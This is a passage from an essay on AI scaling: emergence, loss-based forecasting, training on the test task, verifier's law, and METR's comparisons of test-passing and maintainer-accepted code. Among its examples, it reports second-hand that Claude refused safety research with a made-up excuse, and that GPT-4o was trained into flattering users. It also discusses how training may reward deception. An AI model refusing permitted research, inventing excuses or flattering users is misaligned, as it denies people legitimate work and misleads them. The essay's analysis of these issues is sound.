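They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used exact match or a multiple-choice grade, both all-or-nothing scoring rules. For LaMDA, a Google model family whose answers were public, the jumps they examined disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probability a model gives an answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. They admit that their mathematical explanation falsely assumes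 errors on different tokens are independent, but the curves it predicts look much like the published ones.

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that this work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and later results support them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, still rose sharply when measured by the Brier score. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. In some cases, models that differ only in their random starting values fall into two groups instead of clustering around one average.

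The format of a test also affects when an ability seems to appear. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model became able to retrieve facts during training. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 steps and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000 steps, and verifying statements took longer still. Anyone who tested only verification would have concluded that the ability arrived very late.

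A jump in the all-or-nothing score still matters to users, because a person who needs the product of two numbers has little use for an answer with four of its five digits correct. That score shows when the model becomes useful, though partial credit is better for forecasting.

In a small 2026 experiment that used both measures, an AI safety researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. In the original, a small network, the judge, learns to identify a handwritten digit from only six visible pixels. Two programs then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both search ahead through possible moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

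Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, and all three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3's code was close to gibberish. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made mistakes such as not training it on sparse pixels. In one of its three attempts, o1 built a real search. Code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. Nobody could have relied on any of this code to reproduce the experiment, but the progress was measurable about three years before the overall verdict changed.

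The experiment used only one task, with a list of requirements that one person wrote. Later models may also have seen code for a well-known paper. The experiment can't isolate the effect of lower loss, because developers also trained the later models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The result still counts against nost's forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, unless the improvement came entirely from reinforcement learning.

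### Predicting task scores from loss

Researchers can forecast a larger model's score on a task by training a series of small models, plotting each one's score against its loss, and extending the curve to the loss they expect from the larger model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable curve for only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, scattered widely, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell.

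The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. The earlier study had trained models on different collections of text, including C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on either collection followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, training on C4 seemed much better. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

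Some of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a group of models with a narrow range of loss, but it did show one in a second group with a wider range. CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in one study and an up-and-down curve in another that offered fewer answer choices. The 39% figure therefore applies to these tasks under current practice, and better methods might raise it.

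Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work on small models relies on a more encouraging result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. If this holds, researchers can use one model's score to estimate the score of another model with the same loss. They still don't know how a model will score at a lower loss that no model has reached, because the curve relating loss to ability may bend before then. The result is therefore compatible with the poor record of forecasts.

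Loss is a weaker guide to ability when the training data changes. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same amount of computation but on different data can get different task results. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), the loss of models of chemical structures fell steadily as researchers added parameters and data, but in some settings it failed to predict how well the models did on later tasks.

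### Training on the test task

Scores can also rise at a given level of computation because developers prepare their models for the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it does not require training on any of the actual questions. Developers may mix question-and-answer exercises into pretraining, or choose the training text that gives the best benchmark scores.

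They compared 56 base models, which have had only pretraining and ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They separated older from newer models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. At equal pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained much more from this training, so the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

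This evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't inspect most of the newer models' training data. But they also reproduced the gap by giving the extra training to only one copy of each of the larger older models. The trained copies beat the untrained ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead.

The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and the ARC Challenge (a set of school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). In the usual format, the prompt doesn't list the answer options, and the software checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same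 in both formats, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the lead. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead to less than one point. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

After the adjustment, the apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at given levels of computation shrank to about a sixth. Models with more computation still did better, and more regularly than before. Among the older models, computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before any practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. Scores also rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, down from about 10²². Much of the suddenness of that rise arose because smaller models knew some of the material but couldn't handle the format, as nost had suspected of tests that rely on prompts.

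This kind of preparation isn't cheating. A model that has practised word problems is better at them, which benefits customers who need them solved. But the higher score doesn't show that its developer has found a better way to turn computation into general ability. The study covers open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the sixfold figure may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

Preparing models equally can also make their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to adapt each model to the test task without a separate training set. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, both mathematics tests, were quite different before the adaptation and much more consistent afterward.

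### What a lower loss entitles a developer to claim

A lower loss means that a model better predicts the kind of text used to measure the loss. To claim that the model is also better at legal research, for example, a developer needs to know how legal research scores have varied with loss across other models that were trained on the same data, prepared similarly, and tested in the same format.

If some of those models had a higher loss than the new one and others a lower loss, the developer can estimate the new model's score with reasonable confidence. If the new model's loss is lower than all of theirs, the estimate is an extrapolation, and it deserves trust only if earlier extrapolations on that task were accurate. Outsiders usually can't make either estimate for a leading model, because its developer rarely publishes the loss, the training data or the amount of computation.

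## The argument that scaling improves only what can be checked

Pretraining improves a model without anyone choosing what it should be good at, whereas in reinforcement learning someone has to choose the problems and decide how to grade the answers. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that, going by what people said online, companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so much of the improvement comes from graded practice, it is natural to suspect that models won't improve at tasks nobody can grade.

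### Verifier's law and verifiability

The AI researcher Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, gave this idea its best-known form in July 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. His "verifier's law" says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is more verifiable the better it meets five conditions:

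- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Karpathy (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s, the best clue to whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write the work down as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argues, the best clue is whether the system can practise the task. This requires the task to be "resettable" (the system can start over), "efficient" (it can make many attempts) and "rewardable" (each attempt gets an automatic reward).

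These requirements are looser than Wei's. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable task is increasing the time people spend watching videos. A program can count the minutes, so a system can train on them, but people don't agree that more viewing is better.

Neither Karpathy nor Wei holds the training claim, that AI can get better at a task only if the task can be checked. Karpathy writes that a system can still get better at an unverifiable task through generalization ("fingers crossed") or through weaker means such as imitation. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. His law is that AI will solve any task that is easy to check, which could be true even if AI also gets better at tasks that can't be checked. Taken literally, his word "proportional" would imply that a task with no verifiability is impossible to train for, but he gives no units,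 and it would be unfair to attribute that view to him because of one word.

The evidence for the law also has a gap. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark without quick, objective and accurate checking would struggle to become popular. But if researchers rarely build tests for tasks that are hard to check, the record will contain too few of those tasks to show that AI does worse on them.

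### The 2023 exchange

Some people have defended a position much closer to the training claim. In an early 2023 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, discussed AI systems that design better ones. In the online discussion that followed, a software engineer and a computer scientist argued about where such self-improvement would end.

The engineer proposed a large collection of tasks that software could grade. People would attempt them too, for comparison. The tasks would be too hard for even the top 1% of people to get full marks, and too varied for a system to memorise. One task would be to design an AI system that scored better on the whole collection, so each generation of systems could produce the next.

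The engineer expected this process to pass human level quickly and then flatten out at what they called a "low superintelligence". People would have written the programs that judged the tasks, and human understanding is finite, so the tests could not keep drawing out more ability for ever. (Shortages of computer hardware and robots would also hold the system back.)

The engineer applied the same reasoning to individual skills. When the computer scientist mentioned deception as a dangerous ability that might appear suddenly, the engineer replied that no automatically graded benchmark for deception existed, so nobody should expect the system to be usefully good at it.

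The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Training changes a system only in response to a signal.
2. The signal comes from a check on the system's work.
3. People can write checks only for what they can specify and grade.
4. Skills without a check do not improve.
5. So progress stops where people's checks stop.

### Text as a signal

Training needs a signal almost by definition, but the argument works only if "check" has a broad meaning in step 2 and a narrow one in step 3. During pretraining, the signal is the next word of a text that somebody wrote for another purpose. If that counts as a check, then people have checks for every skill that leaves traces in writing, which is far more than they could specify or grade. If it doesn't count, then much of a model's training uses a signal that isn't a check.

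This matters because, on the narrow meaning, GPT-3 alone refutes the training claim. OpenAI graded none of the tasks that people later tried on GPT-3, yet it could do many that the smaller GPT-2 could not.

A defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker claim, that training on text takes a model only as far as imitation can and going further requires graded practice. Sutskever described pretraining data to Patel as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". People write a lot about chess openings and much less about how they decide that a colleague is about to resign. The weaker claim is plausible because text may contain very little signal about skills of the second kind. But it still leaves a lot of room for progress without checks, because the best writing about any skill reflects more ability than most people have.

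Text also supplies a signal at every word, while a graded attempt may supply one grade at the very end. If a model passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail grade carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when the model passes half the time, 0.08 bits when it passes one attempt in a hundred, and about 0.00002 bits when it passes one in a million. Sutskever told Patel that an attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of steps before anything grades it, and that the model learns relatively little from each attempt.

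Sutskever expects developers to reduce this waste with value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. But Sutskever also told Patel that developers could do the same things without value functions, only more slowly. A value function usually learns from earlier graded attempts, so it extends the feedback from those grades to the steps within an attempt. It therefore helps much more on tasks where checks are slow than on tasks that have no checks.

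### What people can check

The engineer's ceiling assumes that a system can't become more capable than the person who wrote its test. Go is a counterexample. A beginner can write a program that counts the territory and determines the winner, and a system that practises with that program scoring its games can become better than any human player.

Wei gives a similar example from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, checks them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can easily measure an arrangement, even if the programmer doesn't know what the best one looks like. For a valuable unsolved problem like this, it doesn't matter whether the skill carries over to other problems, because the aim is only to find one good solution.

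The engineer answered the Go example by saying that even perfect play is not the same kind of thing as organising an invasion of the Earth. That is fair, but it changes the argument by moving the limit from how good a system can become at each task to the range of tasks that people can grade.

The range of what can be checked is wide partly because checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a grader gives credit to 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Right answers earn more on average, so training still favours them, and the grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts. Now suppose it gives credit to 70% of right answers but 80% of wrong answers that sound confident. Training will then favour confident wrong answers, and more attempts will make the model worse. DeepSeek used preference rewards, an imperfect check, only near the end of training so that the model would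 have little time to exploit them.

People can also create a check by starting with the answer and building the problem from it. In Patel's 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. Someone plants a subtle bug in working code for training a model, and an AI system has to find it. The bug may be very hard to find, but its location is already known, so a grader needs only a rubric (a short list of marking criteria) to check whether the system identified it. Greenblatt said he wouldn't be surprised if companies already did this.

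A system that can plant one bug can plant thousands, which is relevant to the claim that people have to write the checks. Greenblatt told Patel that developers already use huge amounts of AI labour to build training tasks, and that knowing which tasks to build has mattered more than hiring more experts. Patel doubted this, citing a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize as an example of what laboratories will pay for expert data.

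Greenblatt replied that AI companies probably spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5% of it. Experts could likewise be essential even if they account for a small share of spending, though their high price doesn't show that they are the main limit. Neither man had a measurement of how much worse the models would be without them.

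Planted bugs are a limited test because they include only the bugs somebody thought to plant. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, points out more generally that a machine can check only the facts a person chose to state, and that two people would not write the same tests for the same program. People usually judge software by more than such tests, but training a system on the tests alone does not reward it for meeting any other standard.

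### The cost of a check

Checking work can take longer than producing it. Wei notes that this can be true of fact-checking an essay. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years, though proposing it takes a few seconds.

For training, though, the total work a check takes matters more than how it compares with the work of doing the task. One of Wei's examples is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as finding it. But a computer does either almost instantly, so a developer could train a model on millions of such sums. His example of the opposite kind is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build. Any layperson can quickly see whether the site works, but not whether it is secure. If each check took two minutes, checking 5.3 million attempts, the number in R1-Zero's training run, would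 take about 177,000 hours, or 88 years of full-time work.

Training is hardest when results are difficult to check and each attempt is also expensive. Greenblatt told Patel that the least verifiable part of AI research is probably making decisions about very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. He proposes running smaller experiments so that a company can run more of them. This works as long as the small experiments behave like the large ones, which a developer can confirm only by sometimes running a large one.

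Patel raised harder cases, such as running a business or negotiating a trade deal. Nobody can put the other side of a trade negotiation in a sealed software environment and restart the talks a million times. People can judge the outcomes of these tasks, sometimes with great confidence, but the tasks fail all three of Karpathy's requirements. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, warned in a discussion of his essay that verification might be harder than training the models.

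### Easy to check and hard to learn

A system may learn nothing from even a fast and perfectly accurate check. Suppose the task is to factor a 200-digit number that is the product of two 100-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed answer in far less than a second by multiplying the two factors. But there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes with 100 digits, so a random guess at one of the factors has less than one chance in 10⁹⁷ of being right. A model that could only guess would almost certainly fail every attempt, however long the training run. All its attempts would get the same grade, so it could not learn from them.

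Factoring meets all of Wei's conditions except the last, that a check should rank solutions. Wei says that most benchmarks don't meet it either, and that developers can get around this by averaging pass-or-fail grades over many examples. That works when the model passes some of the examples, but for factoring the average would be zero.

A developer could train a model to factor short numbers and gradually lengthen them, and the model might learn a real method. But every published method for ordinary computers becomes impractical when the numbers are long enough. The developer could also multiply known primes together and give the model partial credit for each correct digit of a factor. That would help only if the model could get many of the digits right without finding the whole factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

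Factoring doesn't refute the law, because the law covers only solvable tasks and nobody has proved whether an efficient factoring method exists. But this condition makes the law hard to test. When AI fails at a checkable task, a defender can always say that the task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. Wei's more specific forecast at least has a time limit. Wei predicts that within the next few years, AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

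Research on AI itself is much better suited to this kind of training. Greenblatt told Patel that a researcher trying to reach a given loss in half the time can see when she is halfway there. In mathematics, it is often hard to tell whether an unfinished proof is close to success. He also said that improvements in machine learning usually add up without interfering with one another, so a system can accumulate small gains. A system can therefore learn far more from failing at one task than at another, even when the final checks on both are equally reliable.

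### Skills that nobody tests

The engineer's prediction about deception assumes that scaling improves only skills that can be checked. The computer scientist replied that language models are good at many things nobody trained them to do. A chess engine won't be any good at other games, but a general system trained on many games might well be good at some it has never seen.

Deception also uses abilities that other tasks reward. To deceive someone, a system has to keep track of what that person believes, tell a consistent story and anticipate questions. Practice at tutoring or negotiation would exercise all of these.

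A developer might reward deception without meaning to. Poker can be scored automatically, and players who bluff well tend to win more. Human ratings can also reward deception, though less visibly, since a rater who believes a false answer will give it a good mark. The ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users were supposed to measure whether people liked the answers, and nobody set out to train flattery. So we can infer little about whether training rewards deception from the lack of a benchmark by that name.

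Some anecdotal evidence suggests that models have at least begun to deceive. Greenblatt told Patel he had heard of cases in which Anthropic's model Claude declined to help with safety research and made up an excuse. This account is second-hand, and excuses that people see through are weak evidence of great skill at deception.

The engineer also argued that developers should trust a system only on the kinds of input they have tested, as careful makers of self-driving cars do. This is a sensible form of the evidence claim, but it undermines the prediction about deception. Without a benchmark for deception, nobody has shown that the skill is absent, so the missing test is at least as much reason to worry as to relax.

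None of this shows that models apply their training to new tasks as well as people do. Sutskever said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". In an analogy he offered Patel, one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so.

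Still, almost any useful training relies on some generalization. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that can be checked only with extra information, such as contest mathematics with an answer key. A model can train on old contest problems because the answers are known, but its customers want help with problems that have no answer key. If nothing carried over to those, the training would be useless. People disagree about how far skills carry over, and they can't settle the question by logic. A skill without a check may improve a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how much it shares with the skills that training rewards.

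### Harder tests

If systems improve only where there are checks, progress would stop where the checks stop, but people could write more of them. The engineer's own plan relied on this. Whenever a system failed in the real world, developers would add the failure to the collection of tasks. For example, if a factory robot tripped over chewing gum, later robots would have to cope with chewing gum in simulation.

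The computer scientist argued that a capable system could also invent new tests. When people run out of useful tests, they invent harder ones, so a system at or above human level should be able to do the same and explain to people why the new tests are better. The engineer answered that the system "isn't able to do that". The computer scientist replied that the system then wouldn't really be slightly superhuman, because people could do something with another three to five years of research that it never could.

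This is a good reply to the claim that self-improvement stops just above human level, but a weaker one to the claim that it stops earlier. Writing good tests is itself a skill with no simple automatic check. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to fix the faults of an earlier benchmark, but about 30% of its tasks turned out to be broken. A system that learned to write tests from flawed judgements of what makes a good test might produce many bad ones.

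The subject also matters. The computer scientist compared a system that invents its own tasks to people who set themselves difficult mathematics problems. This works in mathematics because a proof checker can verify a solution without any contact with the outside world. A system can also invent any number of questions about chemical reactions, but answering many of them will require a laboratory.

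Kim suggests that a system could use the same ability more modestly, by creating checks for parts of a problem as it works. An AI system designing a bridge, for example, can check its load calculations even though it can't test whether the town will like the bridge. Such checks may improve the result even if there is no check for the whole task.

The engineer conceded that the three barriers were "soft" and that intelligence could reduce each of them given time. The computer scientist thought ten years would be plenty. By the end, they were arguing mainly about how quickly this would happen and how much control people would keep in the meantime.

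A limit on the range of tasks that scaling improves might also matter less than it seems. Greenblatt told Patel that AI systems could transform the world if they were good enough at research on chips, robots, factories and AI itself, even if they were poor at politics. Much of that research is relatively easy to check.

### The selection claim

The selection claim is that developers keep only what their tests can show to be better. This would matter even if training could improve any ability, because someone still has to decide what to train.

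Sutskever suggested that benchmarks inspire training tasks, which is one way tests shape what models are trained on. He told Patel he had heard that every company had teams that only produced new training tasks, and he thought they borrowed from benchmarks inadvertently. Patel remarked that human researchers who focused too much on evaluations were doing "the real reward hacking".

Karpathy has said something similar about what goes into training. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a 2026 talk in which Karpathy said users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". He attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess, for example, to what the developer had chosen to train it on. He also said that models do very well on what reinforcement learning covered and struggle outside their training data. Dubach's reading is that everything can be automated eventually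 and that verifiability mainly determines the order. If so, some of the unevenness in what models can do comes from commercial priorities, and a developer with different priorities could change it.

Selecting for one skill can also change untested skills. The selection claim and the training claim are easy to confuse because both seem to imply otherwise. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. An untested skill that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test score will then rise by about 0.9 standard deviations on average. With a correlation of zero it won't change on average, and with a correlation of −0.2 it will fall by about 0.4. So if legal reasoning usually improves with coding, a developer who selects only for coding will improve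 both. Selecting for warmth will likewise increase flattery if warmer models tend to flatter more.

Developers can also use tests that are too slow for training, such as a jury's verdict, to choose between finished models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends more evaluation of this kind, in which people who already judge human work, such as law review editors, judge AI work. It cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions.

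Users also select among models. A lawyer who finds that an assistant misses important cases may cancel her subscription without needing a benchmark. Patel said that GPT-4.5's developers had to try the model in practice to learn that it wasn't very good, and Greenblatt said that people at OpenAI famously thought it "a bit of a bust". If a developer keeps a change on a hunch, without measuring its effect, and the change makes its model more useful, customers may switch to that model without anyone knowing why. The selection claim would then be false of the developer's decision, even though the market had selected the result.

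Revenue is a poor guide to whether an individual change improved a model. A new model may include hundreds of changes, and its sales also depend on price, advertising and what competitors release that month. Customers can also reward only what they notice. They will quickly notice that an assistant is slow, but an error in a will it drafted may go unnoticed until the customer has died.

The selection claim amounts to little more than that developers keep changes for some reason, if revenue, complaints and a researcher's own impressions all count as tests. If only benchmark scores count, it is substantial but probably false, since OpenAI also uses hands-on sessions and user trials to decide what to release. It seems more likely that changes that raise a score that is precise and quick to obtain have an advantage over equally good changes whose benefits show up slowly or only to experts. OpenAI's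 release of the flattering GPT-4o update, despite the doubts of some expert testers, fits that pattern.

### Logic and evidence

Part of the argument for the training claim is logically sound. If two answers get the same grade, and no other signal distinguishes them, training has no basis for favouring the better one. A model also stops learning from practice on a fixed set of tasks once it always gets full marks. Under DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from the grades if all 16 attempts at a question are correct, or if all 16 fail. The engineer's ceiling therefore applies to a fixed set of grades, but developers can also train on text and add new tasks.

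Wei and Karpathy make an empirical claim when they predict that AI will improve faster at checkable tasks. There are good reasons to believe it, since a system can make more attempts at such tasks and get a clearer signal from each. The size of the difference depends on how much checkable and uncheckable tasks rely on the same skills, how reliable imperfect graders remain during long training, and how much effort developers put into tasks that are hard to grade. Any of these could change, so a gap between the two kinds of task in today's models wouldn't show that the gap is permanent.

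The training claim is also empirical, and because of the word "only", one clear improvement on a task without an automatic check would refute it. Slow or disappointing results could not prove it, however many there were. The selection claim is harder for outsiders to test, because they would need to know which changes a developer tried, how each one performed on the tests, and which ones the developer kept regardless of the results, and companies rarely publish such records.

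## Whether progress reaches tasks without automatic checks

If scaling improves a system only at tasks with an automatic check, newer systems should be no better than older ones at other tasks. Researchers can test this with tasks that programs can't easily grade but experts can, given time. For example, editors could compare stories by a 2023 model with stories by a 2026 model.

This test can easily become circular. If the editors prefer the newer stories, a defender of the training claim can say that the developer must have found a way to check fiction automatically. But if the improvement is the only evidence of that check, no result could count against the claim. The two sides need to agree in advance on what counts as a check, then look for independent evidence that the developer trained with one. Companies publish little about their training, so outsiders often don't know whether they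 used such a check.

The editors also need to be good judges of stories, and they shouldn't know which model wrote which.

A single comparison can't show whether a gap will last. Suppose systems complete 30% of tasks with automatic checks in one year, 50% in the next and 70% in the year after. If they complete 10%, 30% and 50% of tasks without automatic checks, progress on those tasks is a year behind. If they stay at 10%, they may have reached a limit. A comparison in the first year would find 30% against 10% in both cases.

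### Two explanations for an improvement

Toner asks where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much gains in the graded areas carry over to other tasks. If developers find a reliable automatic grader for legal analysis and models then improve at it, the result is consistent with the training claim, because legal analysis has become a checkable task. But the claim is false if models improve at legal analysis after training only on mathematics and code.

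Developers have several ways to extend automatic grading. They can use a language model as the grader, which may work even on tasks the model can't do well itself. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a good logo from an amateur one. Developers could also ask users of an AI agent to mark each job as a success or a failure, then train the next agent on their answers. This requires an agent that many people already use. Toner, writing soon after OpenAI released o3, thought no agent was useful enough yet, but according to Karpathy, coding agents had become useful by early 2026.

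There is also some evidence that training on mathematics and code helps models with other tasks. Toner reports that, even before the current kind of reinforcement learning, researchers had found that adding code to the pretraining text improved models on a range of reasoning problems that involved no code. Practice at mathematics and code also seems to have taught models some general tactics, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into parts, which could also be useful in law or history.

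The success of a finished product is harder to attribute to spillover. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds, got some strong reviews. OpenAI said it had trained the product with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a new way to grade such tasks on a large scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code meant the model needed only a little practice at browsing. The success would be mostly spillover only in the second case.

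Toner guesses that developers will find automatic checks for some new areas, but only for a small part of what people want AI to do. She also expects enough spillover that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples will produce excellent performance in many other areas. She doesn't know how broad each of those areas will be, which greatly affects how much work developers would have left. One set of examples might cover everything a personal assistant does, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

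### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Software is a good place to measure the gap between automatic tests and human review because people can grade the same work both ways. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that passes its unit tests and that other people can read, test and build on.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with manual review on 18 tasks from two large software projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task several times without seeing the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without more work.

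Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one was missing part of its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken. So the agent had done much of the job, although the estimate is rough and METR's reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

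A program can quickly detect some of these faults, such as bad formatting, so a developer who wanted tidier code could reward it automatically. For faults like that, the gap shows only that passing the tests didn't require tidy code. It is much harder for a program to judge whether documentation is helpful.

METR followed with a larger comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

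To find out how strict and consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

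METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

The study provides only weak evidence on the rate of improvement. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given its standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

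Even a real difference in points per year might not mean that quality was falling behind. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the code that passes the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points rather than 30. But both rates have grown by three-quarters, and code that passes the tests is just as likely to be accepted as before.

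The reasons for rejection are more informative. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the main change was that code that would have failed the tests now passed them and drew complaints only about its quality. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was better code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. Models can therefore improve in ways the tests don't measure, and models from two developers can have similar test scores but differ considerably in those ways.

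This is evidence against a hard limit, but it doesn't show why quality improved. Anthropic may have trained its models with a grader for code quality, or better pretraining may be the cause. METR raises the same issue when it says the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if language models can supply useful rewards for subjective qualities.

### Messier tasks

Real work can also be messy, with vague goals, late feedback, or several people who have to coordinate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features make tasks harder for AI agents than length alone would suggest.

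The researchers counted how many of 16 features each task had, such as being unlike familiar tasks, using up a limited resource or requiring coordination in real time. Each additional feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than they would have predicted from the task's length.

But performance on the messier tasks improved just as quickly. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau among the messier tasks.

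This fits a lag very well, but it is weaker evidence about the training claim than it might seem. Software scored all the tasks, including the messy ones, so none lacked an automatic check. The tasks were also fairly clean compared with ordinary work. Their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend could be different for tasks that messy.

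Their reading of the agents' logs does suggest that checks matter during a task. The agents often struggled to tell whether they had succeeded when they had no easy way to find out as they worked. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, agents had to work out a hidden function and had reason to limit their queries. A grader could easily score the final answer, but the agent couldn't use that grader during the task. So a task may be easy for a developer to train on and still give the system little feedback while it works.

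### Research judged by the people who know the question

Writing a research paper is a nearly ideal test of the training claim, because experts can judge a paper but no program reliably can. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agents therefore couldn't have learned the findings in training or looked them up online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

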